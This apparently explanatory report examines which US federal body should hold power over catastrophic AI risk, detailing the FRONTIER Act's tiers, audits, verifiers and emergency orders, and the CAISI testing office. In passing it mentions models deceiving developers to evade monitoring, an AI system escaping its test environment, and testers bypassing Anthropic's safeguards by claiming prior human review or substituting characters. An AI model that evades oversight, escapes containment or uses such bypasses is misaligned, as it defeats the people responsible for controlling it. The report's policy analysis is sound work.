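# Federal authority over catastrophic AI risk in the United States: where to place it and who should hold it

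## What the authority consists of and who holds it now

Federal authority over catastrophic AI risk means the US government's legal power to examine, restrict or halt the most capable AI models when they could cause mass casualties or very large damage. As of early December 2026, no law written for this purpose gives a federal agency that power. The companies that build these models have agreed to let a small Commerce Department office test them, and a few states have their own safety laws. Several bills in Congress would create a federal power, but they differ widely on who would hold it.

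### What counts as catastrophic

The working definition comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It applies to frontier models: general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, with later fine-tuning counted in. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

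- the model gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or its user.

California's statute on frontier models, in the copy that CounselStack publishes, uses the same two numbers. An amendment sent to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June omits them and describes the danger to critical infrastructure as a disruption "reasonably likely to result in a significant impact" on security, the economy or public health, which leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

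The definition in the FRONTIER Act leaves out several kinds of harm. Because the harm must arise from one incident, the definition does not obviously cover damage that builds up in small amounts. If a million separate frauds of $2,000 each caused $2 billion in losses, a lawyer could argue that no single incident was large enough to count. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that a person could find in similar form elsewhere, and any lawful activity of the federal government, including military use of a model, however many people are hurt. It does not list job losses, discrimination or election manipulation. Nor does it cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the bill's threshold, which officials can raise by regulation but not lower.

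The definition covers risk as well as harm, so an agency with power over catastrophic risk could act before anyone was hurt if it could show that the danger was foreseeable and material. Most of the dispute over who should hold this power arises because the holder would have to make a technical forecast and defend it against a very rich company.

### Six powers, from the lightest to the heaviest

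"Authority" over a model is a bundle of separate powers, and a government can hold the lightest of them without the heaviest.

The lightest power is the power to receive reports. A developer with a duty to report must tell the government when something has gone wrong, so the agency learns what the company has noticed and thinks reportable. The FRONTIER Act requires reports of "critical safety incidents" that fall well short of catastrophe. These include, even when there are no casualties, unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

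Testing lets an agency find out for itself what a model can do. Its staff run the model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced, and try to draw out dangerous abilities. This requires access to the model, computing power and skilled staff. A bad result has no effect unless someone with further authority acts on it.

An agency may also set standards, which can be voluntary or binding. Companies follow voluntary standards if they find them useful or if customers insist. The FRONTIER Act would impose binding minimum requirements on the "frontier AI framework", a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Officials would have 180 days from enactment to write the requirements.

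The government can license auditors or models, and people who favor licensing auditors often oppose licensing models. To license auditors, the government approves private bodies to examine developers. The FRONTIER Act calls such a body an independent verification organization, or IVO, and has it judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. If the government licenses models, nobody may train or release one until an official gives permission. The developer has to prove that the model is safe enough, and delay hurts the developer rather than the agency.

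A power to order corrections lets an official tell a developer what to fix. The FRONTIER Act provides only part of this power. It requires an IVO to have a procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer has carried it out. But the bill protects the license of an IVO whose client ignored sound recommendations, so its drafters evidently expected some clients to ignore them.

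The strongest power is to stop a model's training, sale or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes an emergency order that would do this. The Secretary of Commerce could issue it when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would expire after 45 or 90 days, depending on the type of order.

The federal government has already stopped models without any such law. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the online publication Transformer, reports that the decision came out of a contest among people with access to the president, and that the government's own technical evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. That account rests partly on unnamed sources. If it is right, the practical question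 in 2026 is less whether the government can halt a model than on what grounds it can do so, who decides, and what right of appeal exists. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the emergency order would become the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

No single office needs to hold all six powers. The FRONTIER Act divides them among a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the Secretary of Commerce, private auditors and the lawyers who enforce the penalties.

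| Power | Holder in December 2026 | Holder under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | No agency, under any law specific to frontier models | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Test or assess | A Commerce Department office, with the developer's consent | IVOs, which assess the risk management of the very largest developers |
| Set standards | The same office and its parent institute, voluntary standards only | The Under Secretary, by binding rule |
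| License | No agency | The Under Secretary licenses auditors; nobody licenses models |
| Order corrections | No agency, under any law specific to frontier models | IVOs recommend; the U.S. Attorney General and opted-in states seek penalties for violations |
| Halt a model | The Commerce Department, indirectly, through export controls | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, surveys other bills that distribute the powers differently. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once an AI system has caused certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have the government's standards institute lead the testing and verification of models. Senator Bernie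 Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. A legislator could, without contradiction, want one department to test AI systems, another to halt them, and a third body to license the auditors.

### How an agency gets power, and what a president can do alone

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The statute usually states the task in general terms and leaves the details to rulemaking. The FRONTIER Act adopts the rulemaking procedure in section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code, under which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that has the force of law. Courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute.

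A statute may give an agency a power and authorize money for it, but the agency can spend only what Congress appropriates, so it may lack the staff to use that power. Even the authorization can be limited. When House members tried in June 2026 to authorize more money for federal AI testing, a procedural rule kept their amendments from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, Transformer reported.

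An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to direct how agencies use the powers and money they already have, set up a task force, or invite companies to volunteer. An order cannot impose a duty on a private company or create a penalty unless a statute already delegates that power. It is also easy to revoke, as President Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025. The following month, Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that the plans for the government's AI testing office were unclear.

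Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, illustrates these limits. It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, though for now the new term means the same as the old one. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and has no enforcement provision.

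The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, which ran out in late November, to draft legislative language for a federal definition of "super intelligence" and to assess whether that definition should replace the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Only Congress can make that change. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the same provision of the code, so a narrower or wider definition there could alter which models the bill covers.

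The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate its policy. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can recommend and coordinate, but the departments must find the legal authority to carry out its proposals.

### The office that tests models today

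The closest thing to a federal overseer of frontier models is an office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. The office began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. President Biden directed its creation, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and no statute set out its duties.

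In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". NIST (2025) announced that the center would remain within NIST as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. After Executive Order 14434 the office took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the bills and commentary predate that change and call it CAISI.

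The center lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed its newly chosen director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The department then told Axios that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the center's acting director (*Scoop*, 2026). Raman still held both posts in November, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

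CAISI's practical importance comes from its agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the center access to models before release, which brought in every major American frontier developer, as SecureWorld reported in *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes provided versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff could look for national security risks. The testers found that a user could get past Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text, and the company patched both weaknesses.

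All of this depends on the developers' consent. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mission in terms of voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations. According to Transformer, nobody at a frontier developer or elsewhere in the government has a legal duty to listen to the center's findings. A company could refuse a test, or take one and release the model whatever the result, without breaking any law that the center administers. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House Science Committee, would write the center's existing role into statute, which would make the center harder for an administration to abolish but leave the agreements voluntary.

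The center also does not control whether its work is published. The Associated Press reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, and that members of Congress asked why in August. The halt may not be complete, since NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

The chain of command has become uncertain too. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the center would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that center staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources. The Associated Press also calls the center an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, which is legally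 misleading because the center sits inside NIST, the head of NIST runs it, and no statute protects its director or its findings from the secretary or the president.

### The political calendar and the five positions

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

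Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. These majorities are too small to get most bills past a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes, or to override a veto by Trump, who remains president. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in a full House, 67 in the Senate). A bill creating a federal regulator would therefore need some Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes in both chambers to override his veto.

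The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the main bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, such as incident reporting and audits. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan is reworking the bill to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The debate will therefore cover both where to place federal authority and how much authority the states keep.

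Five positions compete:

- Supporters of a regulator inside the Commerce Department would build on the office that already tests models, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act add that developers need what Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents as a single national standard.
- Those who prefer an energy, intelligence or homeland security department hold that dangerous models are a national security matter, and that Commerce's duty to promote growth could put it at odds with safety.
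- Advocates of an independent agency, among them Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, want a new body with AI safety as its own task and some distance from the White House.
- Opponents of any new regulator would have the government test models by agreement and rely on outside audits and existing liability law, an approach close to the one that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, outlined in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.
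- Defenders of shared authority would have Washington set a minimum that states may exceed, so that the public keeps some protection if the federal regulator is weak or a president declines to use it.

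## A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Supporters of a Commerce regulator point to what the department already has through CAISI, namely testers and access agreements with developers. Another department would have to hire testers, obtain computing power and negotiate access with each company while the models kept improving.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also argue that a single set of duties suits AI models better than several overlapping ones, because a developer trains a model once and sells it in all fifty states. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In the same article, his cosponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill deals only with the handful of companies building the most advanced models. Supporters of an independent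 agency reply that a department with a duty to promote industry should not also police it.

A Commerce regulator could work with other agencies. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer June 2026 draft that would have had CAISI work with the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and with intelligence agencies, according to a Q&A from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Under that arrangement, a civilian office could borrow weapons and cyber specialists and still deal openly with companies, auditors and the public.

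The FRONTIER Act does not make full use of these advantages, because its text never mentions CAISI. A new Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would write the rules, while the testers would stay in NIST under a different under secretary. The bill does not require the two to cooperate, so the Secretary, who outranks both, would have to make sure they do. The bill gives the new Under Secretary no fixed term and no protection from removal.

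### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The July 2026 House text of the bill sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The bill totals revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Duties that begin at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Transparency report on each new model it deploys; incident reports |
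| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents and, if it released a model, publish a transparency report, but it would not need a framework, an audit or an IVO. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, because that power covers frontier developers of every size.

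As with the computing threshold, officials can raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This rule is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary is to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in the efficiency of hardware and algorithms. Those advances mostly call for a lower computing threshold. If developers learned to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing, a model that now takes 2 × 10^26 operations would take 2 × 10^25, and the bill would no longer cover it however dangerous it was. Only Congress could then lower the threshold to cover it. Letting the dollar thresholds rise does protect smaller firms, because inflation and the growth of the industry would otherwise push more of them over fixed limits, but this hardly justifies forbidding officials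 to lower the computing threshold.

### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must state the thresholds at which the developer treats a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, and how it tests models against those thresholds. It must also explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. Developers have one year from enactment to publish the framework.

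Once a year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed its framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can redact trade secrets, security details and its methods of preventing risk if it describes and justifies what it removes.

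All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. When Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced the bill, its release included a statement that connected this duty to an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that same week, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

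The escape also drew attention to a gap in the bill, which requires frameworks to cover the theft of weights but not how to keep a model inside its test environment. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, asked for new language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Employees are another source of information that the bill uses only in part. Any member of the public, including an employee, may report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. But that channel does not cover other violations, such as a misleading audit, and the bill does not forbid a company to dismiss an employee for using it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, slightly overstates the problem when it says that whistleblowers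 have no way to report a violation.

The penalty for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The U.S. Attorney General, or any state attorney general who has opted in, can sue for the money and for a court order to comply. A developer at the bottom of the very large tier takes in about $4.6 million a day, so one continuing violation could cost it more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company fifty times bigger, the same fine would be less than half of one percent of revenue.

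### Private verifiers with a government license

The compliance auditor checks whether a company kept the promises in its framework, while an IVO applies the bill's broader test, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard is more permissive than it sounds. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in losses. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The bill does not require the benefits to reach the people who bear the risk, and it sets no limit on risk that applies regardless of the benefits.

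To get a license, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan to the Under Secretary that covers its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will prescribe corrections. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer ignored its sound advice.

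The idea comes largely from Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification around the country. In a statement on the day the sponsors introduced the bill, Fathom argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. A statute that fixed one method of testing would soon be out of date. Competing verifiers can improve their methods, and the government can withdraw the license of one whose work fails in practice. This approach answers the problem of obsolete rules, but it is weaker on accountability. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed. The only exception is death or serious injury resulting from willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier therefore risks little beyond losing its license, and the developer chooses and hires the verifier.

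A very large developer must give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary receives that judgment within 30 days of the original report, and can demand an extra assessment at any time.

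The bill does not penalize a developer for refusing an IVO's recommendation. Suppose an IVO recommends stronger protection for model weights, and the developer answers that it will consider the matter next year. The IVO can record that the answer is inadequate, and the Under Secretary can read that opinion. But the developer has still complied with this part of the bill, because the penalties apply to companies that fail to hire an IVO, give it access, answer it or publish its findings. A clause on rulemaking refers to "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears among the rules for IVOs. The Under Secretary could tighten the minimum requirements for every developer's framework, but that takes a full rulemaking. Otherwise the government would have to wait until the danger was imminent and the Secretary could issue an emergency order. Fathom, which supports the bill, asked for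 a change that would let officials make companies close gaps early.

The verification system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once an IVO with room for clients is licensed, very large developers have a year to hire one. If officials and companies used all the time allowed, the duty to hire one would take effect about 18 months after enactment at the earliest, whereas the emergency power has no such delay.

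### How an emergency order works

Under Section 8 of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but may act against the Under Secretary's advice.

The Secretary first makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which requires no technical assessment. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This definition is loose because a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm, so a government lawyer could argue that any such chance existing today is "present". A court might well reject a reading that makes the word "imminent" redundant, but under the bill's timetable it would not hear the argument until the model had been off the market for weeks.

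Before acting, the Secretary must notify the developer, hear its views and give it a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this process. If the danger is too imminent, the Secretary may skip these steps, but must explain why in writing and give the developer a prompt chance to fix the problem afterwards.

The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The order must identify the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, and state the conditions for lifting it. Instead of stopping the model completely, the Secretary might bar one use or one group of customers, or allow the model to run only with a specified safeguard. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned copies and any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This prevents a developer from avoiding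 the order by renaming a slightly altered model.

The developer has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing before the department that restricted it. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application, and may appoint the hearing officer. The department must show the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports it.

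A provisional order lapses after 45 days, seven days after the Secretary's decision on a hearing, or when a final order replaces it, whichever comes first. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the factual basis and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger in question, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them; otherwise, it doesn't need one. The Secretary must issue the final order while the provisional order is still in force, and after the developer has either received its hearing decision or let the ten days pass. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding about the facts at that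 point.

The developer can go to court only at this stage. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., has exclusive jurisdiction and must set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The restriction stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge may set the order aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. Courts applying this standard usually defer to an agency's technical judgment. Either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment.

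The developer can also ask the Secretary to rescind an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer has met the order's conditions, or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

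### From a referral to a final order

A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines fit together. Some time after enactment, an IVO finds that a very large developer's newest model, with its safeguards on, gives users unpublished information that helps them make a biological weapon.

| Date | Event | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | None |
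| March 4 | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary | 72 hours from the determination |
| March 5 | The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer three days to fix the fault | No minimum or maximum |
| March 8 | The repair fails, and the Secretary serves a provisional order that suspends public access | Lapses by April 22 |
| March 18 | The developer applies for a hearing | 10 days from service |
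| April 17 | The Secretary upholds the order | 30 days from the application |
| April 20 | The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses |
| April 21 | The developer sues in Washington | The court must set a schedule by May 1 |
| July 19 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it | 90 days from issue |

The public is protected starting March 8, a week after the IVO's determination. If the Secretary had decided that the danger left no time for notice, the model could have gone offline on March 4. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

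The developer must wait 43 days after the restriction before it can ask a judge to review the order. If the Secretary had let the provisional order lapse on April 22 without issuing a final one, no court could have reviewed it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A Secretary acting in bad faith could take a product off the market for six weeks at a commercially important time and never have to defend the decision to a judge. The rule against repeated provisional orders limits this risk but does not remove it.

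The Secretary could also fail to act when a restriction is needed. The IVO must refer the matter "for consideration", but the bill does not require the Secretary to act on the referral, answer it or explain a refusal. If the Secretary had done nothing on March 5, the model would have stayed on sale. Another department could not step in on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, because section 8 would be the only route to such a restriction. It might still act on a different ground, such as foreign policy. To overturn that restriction, a developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk had been a substantial part of the real reason.

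### Who backs the bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23 with two Republicans, Franklin and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the bill's emergency power as unique. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she wanted further improvements. AVERI supports required audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*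 (2026), whereas the bill requires them only for large ones.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the bill could join a larger package for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. Since then, the dispute over state law has divided the bill's sponsors. AP reported that Trump prefers what he calls self-policing by the industry.

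### Other designs built around Commerce

Members of Congress have proposed several other arrangements since 2024. The main difference among them is the officer or body that would act.

| Proposal | Who would act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | A new AI Safety Review Office in Commerce | Lapsed with the Congress of 2023–24 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | CAISI, under a director whom the Secretary appoints | Discussion draft, which its authors split into separate bills |
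| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | A Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Summary published; no bill text as of November 26 |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | No agency named in the sponsors' announcement | Outline published; bill text to follow |

The oldest of these, S. 5616, which Senator Mitt Romney of Utah introduced in December 2024, covered more of the supply chain than the FRONTIER Act does. It provided for oversight of advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power, as well as frontier models. A regulator with that authority could learn of a large training run from the chip seller or data center owner. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary depends mainly on what developers and their auditors report.

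The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, kept the testers at the center of its design. It would have established CAISI in statute, with a director to oversee evaluations of American and competing foreign systems (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan's office proposed to authorize $100 million a year for the center, up from $15 million now, and to let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The draft's main duties applied to frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO were among those who attacked its limits on state law, and the co-chairs of a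 House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its drafters divided it. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, Saxena reported, and the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. This separated the regulator from the testers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, Commerce would have an official with power over developers but no legal guarantee of technical staff.

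Trahan's revision, which she summarized on November 19, repairs the weakest part of the verification system by letting a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary order a developer to make corrections. In the case of the poorly protected model weights, that official could require the repair months before anyone had to argue that a catastrophe was imminent. Senate confirmation would also give legislators a say in choosing the officer, a decision the July bill leaves to the Secretary alone, but it would not stop a president from dismissing the officer later. According to the report that Lau and colleagues cite, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the revision's federal floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu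 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

On the same day as Trahan's summary, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published their outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. These provisions resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, and Maloy's support shows that a federal floor can attract at least one Republican. The announcement does not name who would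 hold the emergency authority, so it does not commit the three sponsors to Commerce. Beyer said they were still taking advice on the text from experts and working with the relevant committees.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) objects that that week's emergency proposals from Congress and California assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe and act on it. The FRONTIER Act partly answers this objection through the IVO's referral, which would give the Secretary a specialist's evidence. The Act's requirement of a technical assessment helps less because it applies only where the department has already published methods.

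The American AI Security Act, a bill from November, would have Commerce write the rules and the National Security Agency review the models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### What the developers propose

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework calls for evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that allow comparison between companies, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate" (a condition on sales to the government). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that these measures have to come in sequence and depend on prerequisites the blueprint does not state. Auditors cannot apply evaluation methods that don't exist yet, and companies cannot publish comparable results without agreed measures. Any Commerce regulator would face the same problem. The FRONTIER Act deals with it by asking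 each IVO to propose its own methods, which lets work begin sooner but may leave the Under Secretary with reports that cannot be compared across companies.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not halt a model by its own order and would have to ask a federal judge to do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first, and a judge reviews the decision weeks later with some deference. Anthropic's design strongly protects against a Secretary who wants to punish a disfavored developer, because officials would have to convince someone outside the executive branch before the company lost anything. But it would take longer, and officials would have to prove a technical forecast to a judge who may have no background in the subject. The delay need not be long, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in other emergencies. Proving the forecast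 is harder, especially when the best evidence is classified or consists of test results that experts dispute.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a wider outline for legislation on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government authority to block models that officials judge unsafe;
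- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like that of employees;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

The waiting period goes beyond the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which delays a developer only if the Secretary finds an imminent danger. Amodei still rejects a general halt as neither feasible nor desirable. Casar, who with Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, answered the same night that Congress must outlaw systems too powerful for people to control. In his view, letting a Commerce official slow or correct such a project is not enough, because the project should not go ahead.

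## The energy, intelligence and homeland security departments

Security agencies already deal with most of the harms on the FRONTIER Act's list. The Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers intelligence from foreign networks and protects sensitive government systems. The Department of Homeland Security helps hospitals, water systems and power grids resist attack. Supporters of giving one of these agencies authority over frontier models argue that officials must understand a weapon to judge whether a model helps someone build it.

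The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. If a model answers a tester's question about warhead design, only someone who knows the real design can tell whether the answer is right. A company cannot simply compile the correct answers itself, because the Atomic Energy Act treats most information about nuclear weapons design as secret even if a private person works it out alone. Much more of the science behind biological weapons and cyberattacks is public, but intelligence agencies may know which groups are pursuing them and where those groups have got stuck, and could aim the tests at those steps.

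The Energy Department also has staff and computers that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI lack. According to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill in the U.S. Congress, its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department also runs leading supercomputers and the classified computing that sustains the nuclear stockpile. The bill lists these assets to support a request for money, but CAISI, with about $15 million a year, has nothing on that scale.

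### Mandatory testing at the Department of Energy

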